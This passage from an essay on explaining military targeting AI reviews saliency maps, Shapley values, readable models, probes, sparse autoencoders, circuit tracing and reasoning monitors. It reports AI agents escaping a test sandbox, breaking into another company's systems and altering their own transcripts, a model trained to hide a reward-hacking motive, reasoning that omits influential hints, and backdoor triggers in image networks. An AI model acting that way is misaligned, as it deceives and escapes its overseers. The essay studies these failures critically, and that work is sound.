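Recent evidence from language models is no more encouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's values for 116 features inside a language model with what happened when the researchers altered those features directly. The values had a correlation of about 0.26 with how much a feature mattered, where 1 would be perfect, and near zero with the direction of its effect. Knowing that a cue mattered is of very little use to a commander who doesn't know whether it counted for or against the strike.

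### What would have changed the label

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. Rudin's example is a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified for a loan if she had owed $1,000 less. For the van, the explanation might be that the score would have been 0.60 without the canvas cover.

Engineers can easily check such a statement by editing the picture, running the network again and seeing whether they get 0.60. A counterfactual that passes is true of the network's behaviour, which no one can assume of a heat map. It would also suit the villagers under the drone's flight path, since the baker could learn from it what to change.

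The difficulty is that many changes would have altered the label. The smallest is often a faint speckle across the whole picture, too subtle for a person to notice and of no use to a baker. Designers can tell the software to consider only realistic changes, such as removing the canvas or washing off the mud, but then the explanation depends on which changes they thought to include. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person. A driver can take off a canvas cover in five minutes but can hardly remove an axle.

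### Testing whether explanations are true

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of heat maps. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers ought to change any explanation that depends on what it learned. The researchers randomised a network that recognised everyday objects in 17 stages, starting with the last layers, and compared the maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many stages, although their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

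They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but could only guess at new ones. Some methods still produced sensible-looking maps for them that traced the shape of a handwritten zero. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network. An investigator could therefore get a convincing outline of the bakery van from a network that had learned nothing about vans.

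Researchers still use the randomisation test, but failing it is not always conclusive. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which applies the test to several methods, cites a 2023 finding that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because the picture's structure remains after the randomising. Passing the test proves even less, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

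Another test deletes pixels, hottest first, and measures the network's score, which should fall quickly if the map is right. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that, on 200 pictures of hand signs, the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times faster when software deleted pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM than when it deleted them at random. Some heat maps clearly do contain information about the network. But deleting scattered random pixels is a weak comparison. Hands usually fill the middle of such pictures, so deleting a blob in the centre might have worked nearly as well. The score can also fall because the network has never seen a picture with holes in it. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks on pictures without the supposedly important pixels, several methods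 did little better than a random ranking.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested heat maps against stricter comparisons, including a blob in the centre and a map of the picture's edges. They had built software to detect AI-made photographs in online shopping reviews. On an early version, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no heat map had a measurable advantage over a random one. On a better version, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one for edited photographs and eight did for wholly generated ones. Methods that repeatedly alter the picture did best, and no form of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. An explanation method may therefore work on one version of a network and fail on another, even when both do the same job. The researchers also warn that beating these comparisons is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

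The same problem appears across types of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs. The ranking of methods on one network had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the ranking on another. On an older type of network, the pixel that Grad-CAM rated most important fell inside a box around the object 98 per cent of the time. Drone builders have good reason to choose networks that need little computing power. On a newer type designed for that, the figure was 55 per cent, lower than the 61 per cent for random points.

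No method they measured put more than 60 per cent of its heat on the object itself. A map that puts little heat on the object may still be faithful, because if the drone's network relies on the mud or the road, the heat should fall there, and a map that neatly outlined the truck would be false. The researchers therefore also calculated a standard faithfulness score, but every method scored close to zero and the score could not separate good methods from bad.

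*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three explanation methods on software that plans delivery routes. They scored almost equally on faithfulness but highlighted different kinds of cause. After a strike, lawyers for the army and for a victim's family could likewise present explanations that point to different causes, and the usual tests might not show which was right.

### Models that people can read

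Rudin thinks people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that are readable from the start. Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. A readable model also lets people see what it leaves out. American judges use a commercial score, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and many may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

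Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. On data from Florida, a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data. She suggests that simple models may often do as well because many models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple.

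This is good evidence against a general trade-off, but nearly all of it comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS is also a weak baseline, since experts designed it by hand. For pictures, Rudin relies on prototype networks. These compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities, so one might label the van a military truck because its rear resembles the rear of a particular army truck. In early trials, these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The comparison is part of the actual calculation, which is an advantage over a heat map. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so it might match the two rears because both are muddy.

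Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for software that picks out people from records. Engineers could replace an opaque score with a short scoring list that gives, for example, two points for sharing a chat group with a known militant and one for changing phones often. An officer could then check each item against other evidence. Although the list would reproduce any mistakes in the training data, someone could at least challenge it.

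Armies would object that militants could learn the list and avoid what is on it. Rudin answers a similar worry about credit scores by arguing that a good score is hard to cheat, because raising it should mean becoming a better borrower. That reply does not work in war, since a militant who leaves a chat group is still a militant. But an army could keep the list secret from the enemy and still show it to its own officers and lawyers.

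She proposes two rules for governments. The stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs as well. The milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule would suit legal reviews of weapons quite well, because it takes little effort to follow and would force an army to show how much accuracy it gains by using a black box.

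### DARPA's programme and radar pictures

The largest military effort in this field was the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of its public toolkit. It aimed to help future fighters "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" machine partners, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) puts it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that this requires more explainable models, better ways of presenting explanations, and knowledge of people's psychological needs. Eleven teams worked on the technology. Another team tried to build a computational model of how people understand explanations, but produced only a descriptive one.

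DARPA's call for proposals contained a chart in which more accurate methods were less explainable. Rudin objected that the chart had no units and no data behind it. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, still used a version of it in July 2021, though he labelled it "notional". Some of his results count against the chart. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, he describes a technique that checks whether a network is using the same parts of a picture as it did in training, and corrects the label if necessary. When the task was to distinguish similar aircraft, the technique raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, removing about one error in nine.

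A ministry that does not trust its supplier may care more about finding hidden triggers, which someone can plant in a network by tampering with its training. A coloured square, for instance, could make the network mistake a tank for a bus. A DARPA team built a tool that helps people find such triggers, and in 2020 people using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. The team also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people who did not plant it could exploit the weakness too.

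The programme produced many methods, but none suited everyone. Its clearest successes were tools for developers. Turek concluded from studies with about 12,700 participants that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

Heat maps are harder to interpret on radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes, and it works in nearly all weather, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright specks. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) observes that only an experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images. Most officers would learn nothing from a heat map over the specks, because they could not say whether the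 highlighted speck was a turret or a fuel drum.

Specialists can get more from these methods. In 2023 Weijie Li and colleagues used Shapley values on MSTAR, a standard American collection of radar images of vehicles, and found that networks relied partly on the ground around the vehicle. They treated the vehicle and the background as whole regions, which avoids the problem of single pixels. Others have applied LIME to radar images. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes an attempt to make the recogniser itself interpretable.

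Armed forces have had time to learn about the weaknesses of heat maps. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence sponsored *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which found that the measures for grading heat maps can be unreliable, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy.

### Before fielding, during a strike and afterwards

Explanation methods are most useful before anyone fields the weapon. Testers can look through thousands of heat maps for something odd. Researchers who did this found that a classifier was recognising horses by a line of text. If many maps of trucks have heat on the mud, the testers can wash the trucks, photograph them again and see whether the scores fall. This experiment shows whether the network relies on the mud, so the testers do not need to trust the maps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated trials of this kind. They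 calculate that, under certain assumptions about how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms. However, the network may still be unsound even if testers find no suspicious heat.

Salmanowitz hoped for much more during the strike itself, expecting operators to know at each point in an engagement what an autonomous weapon had decided and why. An officer with eight seconds could get a map from one of the faster methods, but it might not be a good one. On the graphics processor that Nishankar and colleagues used, a gradient or Grad-CAM map took 20 to 40 milliseconds, LIME about a second and a half, and occlusion 11 seconds. In the shopping study, methods that alter the picture did best, but occlusion, which is one of them, took about 45 seconds per map.

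Even a good map would help her mainly as a warning. If the heat lies on the road beside the van, she has a reason to hold fire and look again. If it lies on the van, she still does not know whether the van is military, and she would do better to use her eight seconds to look for the word "bakery". A map that appears to confirm the label could do harm if she took it as permission to fire. For names drawn from phone records, a readable list of points would be far more useful than any explanation added to an opaque score.

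After the strike, investigators have time for the slow methods. If the army kept the picture and the weights, investigators can paint out the bread rack on the van's roof, the mud and the canvas, one at a time, and run the network after each change. Suppose the score drops from 0.91 to 0.40 without the rack, however they fill the gap, and hardly changes without the mud or the canvas. They can then tell the baker's family that the drone would not have fired without the rack. This does not explain how the network came to treat bread racks as it does, though a search of the training pictures might. Others can check the result, and the family's own experts should have the chance to repeat the experiment, because an army that can choose among several plausible explanations has a reason to prefer one that blames nobody.

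## Research into the inner workings of large models

Heat maps and Shapley values relate a model's input to its output but don't show the calculation in between. Interpretability researchers have tried to decipher that calculation directly, mostly in large language models, which write text, and in multimodal models, which also accept images. Such models are useful to armies because they can process far more reports than a headquarters staff could.

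Suppose a headquarters gives a multimodal model a week of drone pictures and intercepted messages. The model recommends a bakery van as a target and adds a fluent paragraph about the driver delivering shells to a gun battery. An officer can check the claim about shells against other evidence, but she cannot tell from the paragraph whether the shells influenced the recommendation. The model may have responded to the van's route or to an analyst's remark in the file.

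The model turns each word or part of a word (a "token") into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which its layers recalculate one after another. Pictures become lists of the same kind. Anything the model computes about the driver has to pass through these activations, so if the recommendation had a reason, it is somewhere in those numbers.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that detects one concept in a model's activations. To build one for weapons, engineers run the model on 1,000 messages about weapons and 1,000 about other things, and save the activations for each message as a list of numbers. They then fit a weight to each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high for messages about weapons and low for the rest. If the list has 5,000 numbers, checking a new message takes 5,000 multiplications, while the model performs billions for every token.

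Probes can take little enough computation to run while a model works. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on a task to get credit for it.

A probe can show that the activations contain information about weapons, but the model may not have used that information when it recommended the van. Researchers can test this by strengthening or weakening the activations in the direction the probe reads and checking whether the recommendation changes. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most of the weapons messages it learned from came from one listening post, it may respond to that post's formatting. Engineers also have to know what to look for, so they won't build a probe for bread racks until someone suspects that bread racks matter.

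### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also wanted a method that would list a model's concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. Single neurons seemed unsuitable because many respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both the fronts of cars and cats' faces. The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

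A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt version of the activation *x*, and *b* is a learned offset. Each *d* is a feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features most of the time. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

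‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, and engineers choose the number λ to set how heavily it penalizes the use of features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result. Engineers also fix the length of every direction at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

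The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features and miss weak ones entirely. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of 5, and λ is 2. An estimate of 5 has an error of 0 and a penalty of 10. An estimate of 4 has an error of 1 and a penalty of 8, and that total of 9 is the lowest possible, so training leads to the wrong estimate. For a feature with a true strength of 0.8, the total is lowest when the feature is left out. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, partly to correct the underestimated strengths. Missing features are more worrying for targeting, because a weak cue can be enough to push a score over the threshold.

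These autoencoders attracted much money and attention but did badly against simpler tools. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes did almost perfectly. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 fitted them but did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar requests. The team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

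Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets. On average, the autoencoders' features did worse than a standard probe when data was scarce, when it was unbalanced, when labels were wrong, and under distribution shift. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results repeatedly misled the researchers until they looked hard for a good simple method to compare. A ministry watching a supplier demonstrate a new interpretability tool should ask how it compares with a good simple method.

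Features can also respond to more than their labels suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. An officer who saw "weapon" on a list of active features would need to know whether that feature also responds to kitchen knives.

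### Tracing a chain of steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace how one feature leads to another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A list of features does not show these links. They built a "replacement model" in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret stand in for many of the original's neurons. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the two models and which nobody can interpret. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

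For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

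This is much better evidence than a heat map. It identifies an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and an experiment confirms that the step affected the answer. If investigators could do the same for the bakery van, they might find that the model inferred "supply run" from the van's route, and "military" from "supply run", without using the messages about shells.

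But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues stress that the published examples are selected successes. Investigators of a strike would have to explain the particular prompt that led to it, which would probably be a long file of messy reports and harder to trace than a sentence about Dallas. People also have to interpret the graphs, which is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an attempt to automate this work. On two circuits about capitals, its simplified graphs scored 0.53 on a measure of how much influence passes through readable features instead of error nodes.

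### Turning activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces an important method in which a language model describes activations in ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

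This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a code that rebuilds activations well but means nothing to people. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them on. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

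Researchers have already used the method to solve some practical puzzles. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found that someone had translated questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

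In another case, closer to what might go wrong in a headquarters, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and a circuit graph supported this. A model that consults a database about the van could likewise report its own earlier guess as though the database had confirmed it.

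The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements were more often right when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. So "the driver supplies a military unit" would deserve more trust than "the driver delivered forty shells on Tuesday", although the second is the one an officer could check. An officer can easily catch false statements about the file by reading it, but a false statement about why the model recommended the van is much harder to catch.

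The researchers also tested whether the method could uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the program that grades such models' answers, which led it to do odd things such as put chocolate in every recipe. Another AI system, the auditor, then tried to find the motive behind this behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new method, without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

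In that test, the method found the motive when the researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, but missed it when they read a later layer. When the auditor could search the initial training text, it often found the relevant documents almost at once, and the new method added nothing. A defence ministry's investigators may therefore learn more from good records of the training data than from the activations.

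Another approach, which takes less computation, is to translate activations into single words with a fixed calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" of this kind that more reliably shows the intermediate ideas a model uses. With either approach, the text may cover only part of what happens inside the model. In a July 2026 paper, summarized in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing.

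### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is an output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. Officers may still be tempted to treat it as the explanation, because they can read it without special tools.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned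 it.

Suppose the file on the van includes a note that the brigade commander thinks the driver is hostile. The model's reasoning might cover the route and the messages at length and never mention the note, even if the note determined its answer. Investigators could check by deleting the note and running the model again. Chen's team did the reverse, adding cues instead of deleting them. Without such a test, a cue's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

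Written reasoning can still be very useful for noticing trouble, particularly on long tasks that a model cannot finish without writing intermediate steps. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

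The same incident also shows how such evidence can become unreliable. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful alterations. These were all small, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones.

The written reasoning of newer models may be less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. An army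 that approved a model because its written reasoning was informative would have to check after every upgrade whether it still was.

### The position in December 2026

In an update published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey reports that his team at Anthropic now gives priority to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. For years the team had mainly tried to explain a model completely, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

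Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, supported the change with case studies in which simple techniques had been more useful than a nearly complete account of a model. Two of the leading teams have stopped treating full explanation as their main goal, at least for now. This supports the premise that nobody can know why a large model produced a particular output, but it does not show that nobody ever could, which is what Müller means by deep opacity.

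Some researchers are much more hopeful. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that recent advances made it possible to "succeed at interpretability" before models become overwhelmingly powerful. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train one model on a large collection of experiments performed on another. People could then ask the first model questions about the second, including whether the second model's written reasoning rationalised an answer it had already reached.

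In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, he re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it responds to a V shape common to both. If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first using sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

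Critics quoted in the same report were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings. Hilton and Cammarata can both be partly right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a recommendation.

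Experiments published in November partly support Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons, with no extra training, generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons also worked about as well as trained methods. The optimists therefore have a reasonable case that the field abandoned neurons too early, but they have not yet shown that anyone can explain a long, consequential decision by a large model.

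### What a legal review would need

A weapons reviewer needs to know what the model relies on and how likely her tools are to miss something dangerous, but she does not need a complete account of the model. The audit of Claude Haiku gives a rough idea of that likelihood. Suppose she puts the chance of a hidden fault in a targeting model at 10 per cent, and her audit would find such a fault 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 8.6 per cent.

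If each attempt were independent, at least one of twenty audits would find the fault about 96 per cent of the time. But if the tool reads the wrong layer, all twenty will probably fail. The researchers also knew the right answer when they graded the auditor's reports, whereas the reviewer would have to decide which of twenty conflicting reports to believe.

A finding of no faults would be weak evidence until someone had planted many different faults in models like the one under review and measured how often the tools find them. Those trials would also have to resemble wartime conditions, because a probe that engineers trained on clear text may fail on slang, bad translations or messages that an enemy wrote to deceive it. The model may fail on the same material, so both could fail at once, when the probe is most needed.

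The reviewer also needs the model's weights, because none of these methods works on a model she can only send questions to. An army that rents a model may therefore have to let the supplier examine its own product. The work is expensive even with the weights. Training a natural language autoencoder, for example, means training two more copies of the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a free set of sparse autoencoders for some of Google's open models because the cost of training them was limiting research outside industry. Many of the states legally required to review weapons could not afford this work, though a large defence ministry could.

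Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviour that the retraining had added. If a supplier updates a targeting model every month, the reviewer could use this comparison to decide what to test again. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it, so she should be sceptical if a supplier promises that an update has made a model "forget" how to do something.

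### An officer with eight seconds

Translating a model's activations into text is far too slow for use during a strike. Anthropic notes that the system writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token description would take three seconds. Translating the activations for a 10,000-token file, one for each token and one after another, would take more than eight hours.

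A probe is fast enough, and even a modest computer could run one alongside the model. It might turn on a red light when the activations resemble those that testers saw when the model was guessing. The officer could sensibly hold fire when the light came on. But she still would not know why the model chose the van, and she would be trusting the probe because it had done well in tests, which is the same kind of reason Wood would give for trusting the weapon.

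To give her a reason she could judge, the tool would have to correctly identify something outside the model, such as the message that mattered most. She could then read the message and see that "rolls" meant bread. If it took her 30 seconds to read, she would need more time, which no advance in interpretability can provide.

### What investigators would need to keep

An investigator has time for slow methods, but can use them only if somebody preserved the model. In the Hugging Face incident, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. Judging by the public reports, nobody examined the model's internals at any stage.

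After a strike on the van, investigators would need the exact version of the weights, the whole file the model had read, and the random numbers that determined its choice of words. They could then rerun the recommendation and use the descriptions of the model's activations as leads. If several descriptions mentioned the brigade commander's opinion, investigators could delete his note and see whether the recommendation changed. A change would show that the note mattered in this file, even if the descriptions were wrong.

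This standard is realistic, and it suits the present tools better than the other two uses do, because the tools only have to suggest ideas worth testing. When they suggest nothing useful, as circuit tracing did for most prompts, investigators can still vary the file and search the training data. If they find no cause, they should tell the baker's family so, rather than offer a plausible account from the model's own written reasoning, which would be easy to mistake for a finding.

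### From language models to a drone

Unlike a language model, the small network that guided the drone has no written reasoning to read. It also cannot produce descriptions of its activations, so natural language autoencoders do not carry over directly. Probes and sparse autoencoders, however, can work on any network with activations, and a network of several million weights is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. If its last layer has 1,000 neurons and a tester spends five minutes on each, she can examine them all in about 83 hours.

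Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014 with about seven million weights. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

This could matter a good deal for the drone, because a network of this type calculates each raw score as a weighted sum of the outputs of its last layer. The van's raw score for "military truck" was 4.0. If every neuron in that layer had a reliable meaning, the software might report that canvas contributed 2.3, muddy wheels 1.4 and a tall cab 0.9, while lettering on the side subtracted 0.6. These numbers add up exactly to the score and, unlike Shapley values, are the terms the network actually summed. An officer could object that muddy wheels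 prove nothing. The result would be close to the readable scoring list that Rudin recommends, though with many more entries.

For this to work, the neuron that testers call "canvas" would have to respond to canvas over a village road in fog, and not to a baker's awning or a pattern the enemy has painted on a roof. Testers can check this with new pictures, but only for conditions they think of. The drone's network would also have to be as readable as Cammarata's improved one. Drone builders often need networks designed to use little computing power. These may be less readable, and Grad-CAM may work less well on them.

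The objection assumes that the algorithms are opaque, which could therefore stop being true of small image networks well before it stops being true of large language models. That would help with the drone, but armies are also starting to use larger models to sort through files and recommend targets, and the people reviewing those recommendations often have no picture to check.

### Whether partial understanding would excuse too much

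Some opponents of these weapons may reasonably worry that interpretability research will help armies field them without making them much safer. A ministry could announce that it had examined the model's internals and found nothing wrong, and few legislators would know that the examination had only a small chance of finding a fault. The wording of existing rules makes this easier. The Pentagon's directive requires systems to be "explainable by relevant personnel", and a supplier might argue that a probe and a set of labelled features meet that requirement, even if nobody could say why the system chose a particular target.

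The companies that do much of the research also sell the models, so they have an interest in how people judge the results. Anthropic has published the failures of its method in some detail, which counts in its favour. But a supplier with a large defence contract would have less reason to be as open about an audit of its own product.

The opposing argument is that armies have used such software without waiting for explanations of how it works. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, the Israeli army cut its checks to about 20 seconds a name without any advanced interpretability tool to justify the change. If such a tool had shown that the software was flagging civil defence workers, someone inside the army might have used the finding to stop it, whereas withholding the research would not have protected the workers.

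Which argument is stronger depends mostly on what an army would do without the tools. If it would use the system anyway, even a weak audit might save some lives. But if an undecided parliament would otherwise refuse permission, a weak audit could lead to deaths by reassuring people who were right to hesitate.

Reviewers could reduce this danger by using interpretability findings to block a weapon but not to approve one. The evidence supports this distinction, because testers can quickly check a tool's suggestion that a network relies on mud, whereas a search that finds nothing has so far proved very little. Under this rule, a supplier whose audit found no problems would still have to pass every reliability test, and the commander would still have to find out who was driving the van.

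## Experiments and surveys on people who act on machine advice

Software may help a commander find out who is driving the van, but only if she decides better with its advice than without it. An explanation of that advice, even a true one, helps only if it leads her to accept more of the right recommendations, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. Studies of soldiers, students and online volunteers seem to contradict each other. In some, people gave up correct answers because a machine disagreed with them, and in others they almost entirely ignored the machine.

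### Soldiers and cadets

The largest recent experiment on soldiers appears to be in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. On the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers had asked whether participants would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective.

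*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in one study were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people than when it came from machines, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no automation bias, which counts against the common prediction that officers will approve whatever software recommends. Shereshevsky warns, however, against relying too much on a single study.

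*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

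In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for skill may not fully remove the effect of so large a difference.

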